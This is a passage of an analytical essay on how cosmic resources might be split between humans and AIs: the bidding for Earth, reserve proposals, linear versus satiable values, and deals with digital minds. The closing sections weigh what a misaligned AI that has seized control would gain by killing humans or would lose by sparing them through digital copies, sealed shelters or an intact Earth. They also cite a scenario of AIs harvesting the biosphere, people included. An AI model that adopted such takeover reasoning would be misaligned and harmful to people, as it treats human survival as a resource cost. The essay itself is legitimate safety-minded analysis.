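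Who else wants these services matters more for the division between humans and AIs. Imas told Patel that he saw no reason to expect an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans. If AIs don't want human nurses, teachers or singers, they won't bid for them, and humans with a tiny share of resources could still provide these services to one another.

Imas also said that people have often pursued wealth to win the admiration of their peers, which again suggests a contest among humans. Trammell pointed to people who want wealth for political, philosophical or religious influence. They can enter an arms race to shape society and people's beliefs, where one side's spending cancels the other's. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that positional competition has large economic costs as well as causing bad feelings, and suggests a remedy modelled on pollution charges. Such a charge requires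 an authority over all the competitors, and humans with a billionth of the resources could hardly impose that authority on AIs.

### When the richer party is an AI

The objection from rank and esteem is therefore weaker when the rich are AIs than when they are other humans. People can hold their own contests and admire their own winners, however much AIs own. They might lose the esteem that comes from being needed, but AIs' abilities would cause that loss. The loss would be much the same if humans held half the cosmic endowment and the AIs serving them did all the useful work.

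The objection from influence is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on whom people envy. Someone may care whether distant galaxies fill with happy digital minds, with suffering ones or with none. If influence depends on resources, humans with a billionth of the total would have almost no say in which of these happens, however contented they are at home. Giving every mind one vote would not preserve human influence for long. If 8 million AIs had votes and their number doubled each year, they would outnumber 8 billion people within about ten years. Humans could still govern their own territory under an agreed border, but that agreement wouldn't determine who may claim new galaxies or how everyone must treat digital minds. This loss of influence would matter even if humans were perfectly safe.

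For scarce items, the objection holds only where AIs want the same things as humans. An AI with a billion times as much to spend would outbid humans for anything it wanted. It may have no use for a seat at a human concert or an old master painting, but it could well want land on Earth for its matter and sunlight.

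## Earth as a good without a substitute

On the middle estimate, a billionth of the cosmic endowment, divided equally among all people, would give each person fifty stars. Those stars would supply more energy than their owner could ever use, but they wouldn't make Earth any larger. If AIs bid for land on Earth, what the owner could afford would depend on how many stars the AIs offered. Someone who wanted only to stay in the valley where they grew up could be outbid.

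*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes a similar point about prices. If machines can reproduce all human labour, wages and the price of computers may fall relative to the prices of housing, energy and food. Low prices for other goods would not help someone who mainly wants the one that has become expensive.

### Would a perfect copy do?

People have at least four reasons to want Earth in particular. It has their homes and ancestral places, its biosphere, the original objects and sites of human history, and a surface where humans can live without life support.

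The habitat is the easiest of these to replace. According to the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, 15% to 20% of Sun-like stars have planets of about Earth's size at distances where the surface might be temperate, and the nearest is probably within 15 light years. But a planet of the right size and temperature may not have breathable air, which living things took billions of years to produce on Earth. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec called humans ill-equipped for space because their bodies are adapted to Earth. Engineers could build habitats with air and gravity, but these would not fully replace Earth unless they also ran themselves, because the residents would otherwise depend on the machinery and on whoever maintained it.

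Settlers could in principle carry every species to another planet, which would satisfy someone who values the species themselves or the beauty of a forest. It would not satisfy someone who values the biosphere's unbroken history in one place, because the copied forest would have been planted, while the original grew by itself. Gleiser (2025), in *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe*, bases a life-centred ethics partly on Earth's rarity and uniqueness among trillions of worlds. Copies would make living planets less rare, but Earth would still be the one where this life began.

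A copy of a historical object won't satisfy anyone who wants the original. But most originals can be taken off Earth, and a spacecraft could carry the contents of every museum. Ruins, painted caves and battlefields are harder to move, because people value them partly for what happened at the site.

Homes fall in between. Hundreds of millions of people live outside the country of their birth, and many have made new homes they would not want to leave. If a whole community moved together to an exact copy of its town, some members might soon stop minding. Others would always mind, especially if they had left behind graves or holy places. Their grandchildren, born there, might feel attached to the copy instead. Earth is irreplaceable to particular people because of their ties to it. Those ties could weaken over generations, but that would not help the people who have them now.

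### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say they would not give certain things up at any price. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that people resist trading for other values, especially for money. Baron and Spranca suggest that these values express absolute rules about actions, such as "do not destroy a forest", rather than judgements about results. This would explain why people who hold them often regard destroying a small forest as just as bad as destroying a large one.

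Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firm the refusals are. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, and 58% gave the absolute answer that cutting all the trees in an old-growth forest was unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked to imagine a large enough benefit, 69% of those students could think of one, but across all 13 actions only about 10% of the absolute answers changed. In a later experiment, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the questions for which people had to look for exceptions, and barely changed on the others.

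Most of the exceptions were trades of like for like, such as losing one species to save several. Someone with this attitude might give up part of Earth to protect the rest, but would refuse to exchange that part for a galaxy. Even proposing such an exchange can cause offence. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people reacted with moral outrage to trades that put a money value on something sacred, and then tried to reaffirm their values.

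These were answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody can act on them consistently. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a person who refuses every offer behaves as if the protected thing had infinite utility, an idea that may not be coherent. Anyone who valued a forest infinitely would spend everything they had to improve its chances of survival even slightly. The refusals are better evidence that people would resist selling Earth than that no offer could persuade them.

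Some communities have refused very large sums for their land. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States had taken in 1877. The Sioux declined the money and asked for the land, and the unclaimed fund has since grown to more than $1 billion.

Ordinary compensation for forced relocation has a related problem. Authorities usually pay the market price, but owners who would accept that price can sell at any time. Those who haven't sold mostly value their homes more highly, so a forced sale leaves them worse off. Some laws add a premium for this reason, such as Michigan's constitution, which requires at least 125% of market value when the state takes someone's main home.

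Humans who already hold a billionth as many resources as the AIs might not give up Earth for any premium the AIs could offer. The argument from abundance assumes that these humans have nearly everything wealth can give them. If so, more wealth is worth very little to them, and AIs have nothing left to offer that would make up for losing Earth.

### Why AIs might want Earth too

This matters only if AIs have a use for the planet. At first they would rely on it heavily, because the data centres, power stations and chip factories they need are all here. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy on one finite planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals, though it makes an exception for an AI economy that operates entirely in space.

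Earth is also a large store of matter located where expansion into space begins. It contains about half of the rock and metal in the inner planets and the Moon, though its stronger gravity makes that matter harder to lift than Mercury's. Moravec expected that as machines spread and the frontier shrank, their success would depend increasingly on making better use of the matter they already had. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AIs learn to run the economy without humans, then harvest the biosphere, including people, for building material and fuel.

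AIs might also value Earth as the place they came from. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) mentions that superior beings might enjoy keeping Earth's life as a specimen of historical interest. An AI with this motive would want to preserve the planet, so it could share Earth with humans more easily than an AI that wanted to mine it. But it might object to humans altering the planet, and its interest in Earth might last long after it had found better sites for industry.

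### A market for Earth

A simple model shows what would happen if humans and AIs had to bid for Earth. Suppose that nobody owns the planet at the start and an auction sells all of it. Humans have h times as much wealth as the AIs and spend a fraction s of theirs on Earth, while the AIs spend a fraction a. Each side gets a part of the planet in proportion to what it spends, so the humans' part is

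hs / (hs + a)

Let humans hold a billionth of the AIs' wealth and spend half of it on Earth. If the AIs spend only a millionth of theirs, humans get

(5 × 10⁻¹⁰) / (5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.05%

If this means 0.05% of the land, humans get about 75,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Panama, or nine square metres for each person alive. The AIs have outspent humans by 2,000 to one on something the AIs hardly care about. Even if humans spent everything they owned, they would get only 0.1%.

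A millionth of the AIs' wealth is 400 trillion stars, so land would cost about 2.7 stars per square metre. A person who spent all fifty stars would get about 19 square metres, enough for a parking space but not a house. As with influence, a larger cosmic endowment would not get them more, because the formula contains only the ratio of human to AI wealth.

Humans would get half of Earth only if the AIs spent no more on it than humans did, or at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the AIs' wealth. The table shows how the result varies.

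| Fraction of their wealth that AIs spend on Earth | Humans' part if they spend half their wealth | Humans' part if they spend 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth (10⁻⁶) | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| One billionth (10⁻⁹) | 33% | 1% |
| Half a billionth (5 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 50% | 2% |
| One trillionth (10⁻¹²) | 99.8% | 91% |

Spending half of everything on Earth is a generous assumption. Kramer and Mercer (1997), in *Valuing a Global Environmental Good*, found that American households would pay a one-time average of about $21 to $31 to protect an additional 5% of the world's tropical forests. People would surely pay more for their own homes than for distant forests. Still, the survey suggests that people will sometimes pay far less to protect nature than their refusals to sell it would imply.

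The AIs' spending is even harder to guess. The model assumes that they spend a fixed fraction on Earth whatever it costs, which makes sense only if they want this planet in particular. If they just wanted matter, they would buy whatever was cheapest, and Earth would cost no more than the same mass elsewhere. Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass, so while AIs were confined to that system and priced everything by mass, humans spending half a billionth could buy less than 0.02% of the planet. Once the AIs held 4 × 10²⁰ stars, Earth would be about 10⁻²⁶ of the total, and humans could easily buy all of it. The market is therefore most dangerous to humans early on, or if AIs have a lasting interest in Earth itself.

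### If humans start as the owners

Humans own Earth now, and that greatly changes the result. In the auction, their only wealth is what they hold elsewhere. If they start as owners, Earth is part of their wealth, and every bid by the AIs makes them richer.

Let P be the price of the whole Earth as a fraction of AI wealth. Humans now have h + P and still want to hold half of their wealth in the form of Earth, while AIs still want to spend a on it. The price at which all the land has a holder is

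P = (hs + a) / (1 − s) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶

At this price, humans keep about 50% of Earth instead of 0.05%. They sell the rest for a millionth of the AIs' wealth, which raises their holdings elsewhere about a thousandfold, from 50 stars per person to about 50,000. If the owners refuse to sell at all, they keep the whole planet.

But Earth has many human owners, and some would trade their land for the 50,000 stars. A neighbour who had refused every offer might then have to live beside a mine. Selling land piece by piece could destroy a forest or river system that most of the owners wanted to keep.

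A land tax could also force owners to sell. Suppose humans refuse to sell and a government taxes their land based on the price AIs would pay, which is about 2,000 times the value of everything else humans own. An annual tax of 0.05% would then cost as much as all their other wealth. They would have to sell land to pay each bill, and would eventually keep little more than they could have bought at auction. If the government returned the revenue to humans in equal payments, they could use it to pay the tax, so the effect depends on both the rate and who receives the revenue.

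If AIs had a right of compulsory purchase, owners could not refuse to sell, and the outcome would depend on the compensation. If AIs paid only what the land was worth before they started bidding, humans would have twice their other wealth and could buy back about 0.1% of Earth. If AIs paid the full price of 2 × 10⁻⁶, humans could buy back half of Earth. But they might not get back the places they had lost, and the AIs could use the same right to take the land again.

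### Separate rules for Earth

Because the problem comes from AIs' wealth elsewhere, one remedy is to divide Earth under its own rules and the rest of the cosmic endowment under whatever rule suits it.

An open market gives people the most choice. Those who would rather have 50,000 stars than a garden can sell their land, and AIs that need a particular site can pay for it. But, as in the model, anyone who starts without land gets almost none, and owners who want to stay can be pushed out by taxes, compulsory purchase or their neighbours' sales.

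Joint use would let both sides have the parts of Earth they want most. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) proposes selling AIs the planet's interior, along with uninhabitable land on the surface. The AIs would get metals and stable temperatures, and humans would keep the rest of the surface and share the proceeds. But the surface depends on the interior. Currents in the liquid outer core generate the magnetic field, and removing much of the mantle would weaken gravity and collapse the crust. All the heat from underground machines would also have to escape through the surface. Limited mining could avoid most of these problems, but it would give AIs far less than the whole interior.

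Baum and Owe also consider how humans and much more advanced beings could coexist. They doubt that preserving Earth's life would have much value without preserving Earth itself, and they prefer to keep humans and the advanced beings physically far apart. They propose a reserve in which Earth and its surroundings remain for humans and other existing life, while whoever controls the rest of the reachable universe turns it into whatever has the most moral value. They leave the boundary open, noting that the reserve could include the whole solar system or even the Milky Way without taking much from the rest. It would have to extend some way beyond Earth, since solar collectors nearer the Sun could block the planet's light.

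*Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, recommends a similar reserve for a different reason. According to the essay, people who fear being replaced will find it hard to think clearly about whether a stranger future might be better than one full of humans. A permanent guarantee of Earth or the solar system would remove that fear, and would set aside one star system out of a possible septillion (10²⁴).

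Baum and Owe take seriously the objection that a reserve wastes matter. If beings made from Earth's atoms would have better lives than its present inhabitants, keeping the planet as it is means giving up some good. They call the case for a reserve strong but not definitive. The answer to the objection is that the same amount of matter is available elsewhere, while the people and places the reserve protects exist only on Earth.

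A reserve that nobody may sell would also deprive humans of the thousandfold gain in the model. How much this matters to them depends on the utility curve. With a ρ of 1.26, a thousandfold rise above $100 billion a year adds only 1.3% as much well-being as the rise from $10,000 to $100 billion. On the logarithmic curve it adds 43% as much, so a ban on selling would be a serious loss to people who didn't care about Earth. A reserve could let individuals trade their places on Earth for stars, as long as the land then went to other humans.

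Both proposals are mainly about what humans should choose if they get to decide, but AIs could prefer a different division of territory. Baum and Owe mention Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which advanced AIs occupy Earth and the inner solar system and humans have to move outwards. Moravec favoured leaving Earth to ordinary humans, but also described how this might fail. In a prediction archived by Elon University, he imagined a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its robot laboratory running unsupervised in space. The machines become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and convert all the material around them into more machines. They would never have agreed to stay away from Earth, so the people there would need some way to keep them out.

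## Values for which more resources always matter

Suppose humans keep Earth as a reserve and also hold a billionth of the cosmic endowment. The people alive then might live about as well as if humans owned everything. But AIs would decide what happens to nearly all the matter and energy within reach, and on some moral views that decision matters far more than how well eight billion people live.

### Astronomical waste

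If a value is linear, twice the resources are always twice as good. The best-known example is the view that more good lives are always better. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives are at stake on this view in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars there at 10¹³. If each star supported ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. It could hold far more digital minds. Bostrom estimated that computers around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸.

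Bostrom used these figures to compare delay with permanent loss. On the cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of even one billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Failure here means an outcome that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can achieve. A future in which AIs wasted the rest of the endowment would therefore count as a failure even if every human lived well.

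If humans received a billionth of the 4 × 10²⁰ available stars, with ten billion people around each, there could be 4 × 10²¹ people, about 500 billion times today's population. If humans received half of the stars, there could be 500 million times more people than with a billionth. For someone who wants as many good human lives as possible, the smaller share loses almost everything that half would have provided, and the ratio is the same however large the total is.

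People who aren't utilitarians can reach the same conclusion. Bostrom points out that value could lie in relationships, character or beauty. The conclusion still follows if a significant part of that value keeps adding up as lives multiply, and if later lives don't count for much less than earlier ones.

More resources let humans do more, but don't ensure that they will use those resources well. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that on a linear view of value, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. They also argue that scale isn't enough, because the best uses of matter probably produce far more value than nearly all others. Humans who used half the cosmic endowment to support merely pleasant lives could miss most of the value within their reach.

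### Does value have a ceiling?

Linear values imply choices that can seem fanatical. Someone with linear values would choose a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect future across the reachable universe, and a 99.999% chance of extinction, over a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. The reachable universe is so much larger than the solar system that the gamble has the higher expected value.

One way to avoid this result is to hold that value has a ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that whether this works depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilizations, then nothing that starts from Earth can change the total much. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so the value Earth's civilization adds would still rise almost in proportion to its resources.

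If the ceiling applies only to the difference that Earth's civilization makes, a solar system full of good lives might come close to it. The stakes then depend mainly on how the view treats suffering. Suppose it adds up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each, and a single star system of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit. A single star system of terrible lives, anywhere among 4 × 10²⁰ stars, would get halfway to the lower limit and cancel half of all the good that anyone could achieve. Someone with this view has little reason to want a larger share for humans, but a very strong reason to care what AIs do with theirs.

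MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that few plausible moral views are easy to satisfy. But they consider only views on which each future's value can be given a number, and they concede in a note to their companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), that most people's values are probably not like that. The note also describes someone who thinks things are about as good as they can get if friends and family live well and the future isn't terrible, and a tiny share of resources would satisfy that person.

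People who are unsure whether value has a ceiling have no agreed way to weigh the possibilities. They could rate extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, then average a future's scores across the views. In an example from *No Easy Eutopia*, a utopia in the solar system scores 0.8 on two views with a ceiling and 0.0001 on a linear one, so someone equally confident in all three would rate it at about 0.53. The problem is that this method gives the linear view less weight as the known universe grows. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the method would have had to cut the linear view's weight by the same factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour methods that give linear views more influence, though they draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

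### When a small human share loses little

A person can accept all these numbers and still deny that empty galaxies are a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality is about making existing people happy, not about creating more happy people. On this view, nobody is worse off when a possible person never exists.

Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of the view would give people no reason to protect future generations from climate change. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that this objection is weaker than it seems, because one can consistently think that creating happy people is neutral and that preventing harm to whoever will live is good, even if the policy that prevents the harm also changes who is born.

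The division can still matter even if one accepts Narveson's slogan. Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones, so they would care if AIs filled galaxies with suffering. People alive today might also have uses for far more than a billionth of cosmic resources. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but suggests that future technology could turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers. He sees no clear reason why the benefits of these must diminish sharply.

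Considering only existing people also changes how much risk seems acceptable. Bostrom (2026) takes this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, whereas the total utilitarian in his 2003 paper would wait millions of years to reduce the risk by one percentage point. He stresses that a full answer would have to consider more than his models do.

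Others think AIs might use the rest of the endowment just as well as humans would. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AIs might contain nothing people care about, with the "Worthy Successor" view, on which a great future has to be radically different from humanity today. On the second view, someone with linear values could favour leaving almost everything to worthy AIs.

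People disagree about whether AIs would come to have good values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possible outcomes of careful reflection: almost no one agrees about what is good, humans agree with one another but not with AIs, or many humans and AIs agree. People often assume the second, in which human ownership matters most. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it, because shared human preferences seem too vague to determine the best use of a galaxy. Two people who both want as much pleasure as possible could still disagree about which experiences to create. If something did lead humans to agree that precisely, such as moral facts that any mind could discover, it would probably lead AIs to agree too.

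If everyone disagreed about the best use of the stars, each person would think that other humans wasted them almost as badly as AIs did. If so, for linear values, how resources are divided between humans and AIs matters less than whether the owners are trying to find out what is good. This argument assumes that the best uses are very rare. Someone who thinks a galaxy of free and happy people is nearly as good as a galaxy can be has good reason to prefer human owners to AIs that might create no conscious beings at all.

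### Comfortable but permanently disempowered

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that humans could live as well as their allotted matter allows and still suffer an immense loss. AIs with mature technology would have no use for human labour, so they would have no motive to mistreat people for gain the way farmers mistreat animals. People might even keep some autonomy and make their own decisions. But they would have only a tiny allotment of matter and so could never grow to match the AIs in charge, a condition Nesov calls permanent disempowerment.

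A given amount of matter can perform only so much computation. With enough matter, human minds might grow to rival the strongest AIs, and their descendants, many of whom might never have been biological, might go further still. A fixed allotment eventually stops that growth. It also limits how long humans and their descendants can last, because what remains long after the stars have burned out will slowly decay, and a civilization with a small store will have to shrink or end sooner than one with a large store.

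For people alive today, the limit on growth is very far off. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, the Sun alone could run about 10¹⁵ human-sized minds for each of them, and a billionth of the endowment would give each person fifty more stars. Spreading one mind across several stars would slow it down, because signals between stars take years. The limit would matter much more for how many descendants there could be and how long they could last, so how serious it is depends largely on whether one values those extra lives and years.

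Nesov concludes that rushing to create superintelligence is a mistake. If humans waited even 1,000 years, they might keep far more of the endowment, and he thinks a society capable of that pause could probably manage its other self-made dangers too. One commenter replied that the comfortable outcome is fragile, because AIs that cared slightly less about humans would let them die out and AIs that cared slightly more would share power with them.

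### When digital minds have the stronger claim

Linear value can also count against a human share. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom use the name "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, and three of these depend little on any particular theory of well-being:

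- **Cheap copying.** A computer can copy a mature mind as soon as hardware is available, while a human baby takes nine months to produce and years to raise. A digital population could grow as much in part of one human lifetime as a human population does in centuries.
- **Low living costs.** Digital minds need no housing or transport, and pollution and disease don't harm them. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.
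- **Speed.** Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, and perhaps millions. It could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Since speed benefits minds that already exist, it counts even for people who see no value in creating new ones.

The commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that copying would make digital minds numerous but not more efficient, and that the paper gives little evidence that they would be cheap to run. Shulman's later figures provide some evidence, since a digital mind as efficient as a human brain would need about 1/75 of the energy the average person uses now.

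If digital minds can have good lives, what people do with resources could matter more than how much they have. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, a star could support 10²⁵ digital minds or 10¹⁰ biological humans. A billionth of the cosmic endowment used for digital minds would then support two million times as many lives as half of it used for biological humans. Bostrom's figure for biological humans was deliberately very conservative, so the real gap is probably much smaller.

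A total utilitarian would still regard resources spent on biological humans as mostly wasted. Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian view requires people to give them everything and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. More ordinary principles could have a similar effect. If governments paid every mind the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. But equal treatment may not require equal payments. Many welfare states already pay disabled people more because they need more.

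Shulman and Bostrom offer policy C, a split of 99.99% to 0.01%, as a compromise. The table scores each of their three policies on three standards, as a percentage of the best result on that standard. They give the figures for policy C in the first two rows, and the last row adds a linear value that counts only human lives.

| Standard | A: 100% to humans | B: 100% to super-beneficiaries | C: 0.01% to humans, 99.99% to super-beneficiaries |
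|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Far below B | 100% | About 99.99% |
| Ordinary human view | 100% | Humans get nothing | 90% or more |
| As many human lives as possible | 100% | 0% | 0.01% |

Bostrom's earlier doubt about diminishing benefits is a reason to doubt the 90% figure. The utility curves for individuals partly support that figure. Even on the logarithmic curve, 0.01% of the cosmic endowment provides about 89% of the gain over $10,000 a year that the whole endowment would provide. But someone who wants as many human lives as possible would find policy C almost as bad as policy B.

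### Why satiable and linear values trade well

Policy C does well by both standards because the first small share of resources provides most of the benefit for a satiable interest, and giving up that share reduces a linear value only in proportion.

Suppose that without a deal, humans and digital minds would enter a winner-take-all contest that humans would win with probability p. If having everything is worth 1 to each side, the contest is worth p to humans and 1 − p to digital minds. Policy C is worth about 0.9 to humans and 0.9999 to digital minds, so both prefer it whenever p is between 0.01% and 90%. If both had linear values, no division could be better than the contest for both, because their shares would add up to 1 and so would their chances of winning. Both could then gain from a deal only if the contest itself used up or destroyed resources.

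MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar trade between people with common-sense values, who turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians, who take all the other galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. Trade can also work when the parties care about different places or times. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* explores such deals for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Shulman and Bostrom would include protection against extremely bad lives in their compromise, since humans can thrive without creating such lives.

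It helps to make these deals early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to share future resources before either knows which of them will dominate. In the contest above, once the humans' chance of winning falls below 0.01%, digital minds do better by refusing policy C.

### When the trade fails

Becoming rich could turn humans from satiable traders into linear ones. A note to *Convergence and Compromise* represents a person's preferences as

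U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on others, and f flattens as x grows. Poor people spend mostly on x. Once they are rich enough, nearly every further dollar goes to y, which never loses its value. Someone who would settle for a tiny share today might want whole galaxies after receiving it.

Those further wants might not be altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of the income their wealth would produce at a 5% return. This is weak evidence that greater wealth alone would not make people much more altruistic.

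When both sides have linear values, they can both gain from a deal if the same resources can serve both. People who value only pleasure and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of each. But groups with very similar aims may have nothing to trade. If two groups want to devote the galaxies to worshipping different gods, every galaxy one gets is a loss to the other. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes deals in which people move resources from personal projects to goals they share, but these are also impossible if their values have nothing in common.

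Political institutions can also block good trades. If only a few people hold power, they may not include anyone who would use resources well. A majority can ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that markets and democracies can be adapted to keep allocating goods and accommodating disagreement in the far future, without radical new institutions. But a majority of digital minds could vote to end the humans' share, so democracy alone would not protect policy C.

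MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, the value of the future would fall by only two percentage points on a view that weighs good and bad equally. If bad things counted 100 times as much as good things, the future would be worse than extinction. Laws already forbid many kinds of blackmail, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that parties with very different values could agree on a lasting ban that reliably prevented these threats.

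## What it would cost an AI to leave humans a share

The third premise is that AIs would lose almost nothing by leaving humans a tiny share. The simplest test is a single AI that has already taken control and has no rivals. If its values are linear in resources, giving humans a billionth of the cosmic endowment reduces what it can achieve by a billionth. But humans have to stay alive to receive anything, and because they live on the planet where the AI's industry starts, the AI would also lose something by keeping them alive there.

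In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) for misaligned AIs, whose aims conflict with what their makers intended, after they had seized nearly all power.

### Copies, shelters or an intact Earth

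The share of its resources an AI would give up depends on how much of human life it preserves. It would give up the least by scanning people's brains and keeping only digital copies. Greenblatt estimates that this would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, perhaps less. He counts it as death if the person would object, but not if they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that most ways of copying people would include a step that most people would call death. The AI could also store the copies and never run them, which would take even fewer resources but be no better for the people than dying.

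Keeping people alive in their bodies would require more of the AI. It could build sealed shelters, move everyone into them, and then boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, and pause only while it moved people in. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

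Of the three options, keeping Earth intact would take the most resources, because the AI would have to do most of its growing in space and avoid blocking the planet's sunlight. Greenblatt still expects this to take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. It is also the only option that would preserve the homes and forests that people could not replace.

### What Earth's sunlight is worth

Earth catches 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares a request for that much sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. This comparison measures the gift against one star. If the AI can reach 4 × 10²⁰ stars, the cost is

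(4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) / (4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 10⁻³⁰

of the total, and Arnault's contribution falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars. Ord estimates the power of all the starlight in the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which gives a fraction about four times larger. The difference hardly matters with numbers this small.

Keeping human bodies alive would take even less. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the energy needs of eight billion human bodies at 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight Earth receives. Growing food and running shelters would take more, but even a hundred times as much energy would be about 1/2,000 of that sunlight.

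Leaving sunlight for Earth is harder than these figures suggest, because a collector orbiting nearer the Sun moves faster than Earth does. A gap in a Dyson swarm would not naturally stay between Earth and the Sun, and new collectors would keep drifting into it. One solution is to keep a whole ring clear, so that Earth has sunlight wherever it is in its orbit. If the Sun were a point of light, the ring would need to be as wide as Earth looks from the Sun. With R as Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun, the ring's part of the sphere would be

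R / d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 100,000 times the area of a gap that followed Earth. The ring would have to be wider still to let through light from the Sun's whole disc, which is 1.4 million kilometres across. At Mercury's distance it would be about 860,000 kilometres wide and take up 0.7% of the sphere. Every orbit around the Sun also crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so collectors would have to turn edge-on as they passed through the ring. If they could turn only when Earth was behind them, the loss would be much smaller.

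The collectors also give off heat. If a complete swarm radiated the Sun's energy evenly in all directions as infrared, Earth would receive about as much heat from the swarm as it now gets from the Sun. With normal sunlight also coming through the ring, the planet would warm by roughly 50 °C. To prevent this, the AI would have to aim the infrared away from Earth, which takes careful design and constant maintenance.

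Even so, 0.7% of one star is about 2 × 10⁻²³ of the endowment, and the entire Sun is 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of it. Almost all of the loss that Christiano and Greenblatt estimate for the AI must therefore come from something other than the resources it gives to humans.

### Why delay costs more

A gift of sunlight reduces what the AI gets from one star, but a delay in launching its probes reduces how many galaxies it can ever reach. The radius r of the reachable sphere is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year per year. Since the volume is proportional to r³, a small change in the radius changes the volume by three times as large a fraction:

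ΔV / V ≈ 3 × Δr / r = 3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

A yearly loss of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ a month. Ord's published rate of one part in five billion a year (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) agrees with the yearly figure after rounding. He also calculates that waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, compared with 0.018% using the yearly figure here.

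The result barely depends on the speed of the probes. At half the speed of light, the reachable sphere has half the radius, but that radius also shrinks half as fast, so the fraction lost each year is the same.

If an AI waited a month to save human lives, it would lose over ten billion billion times as many resources as it would by leaving Earth its sunlight forever. Giving up the Sun itself would be equivalent to a delay of less than half a thousandth of a second. The AI would give up more by granting humans a billionth of the cosmic endowment than by waiting the month, since it takes five and a half years for a billionth to become unreachable. A trillionth corresponds to a delay of two days, so the AI would lose 15 times as much by waiting the month as by giving humans that share.

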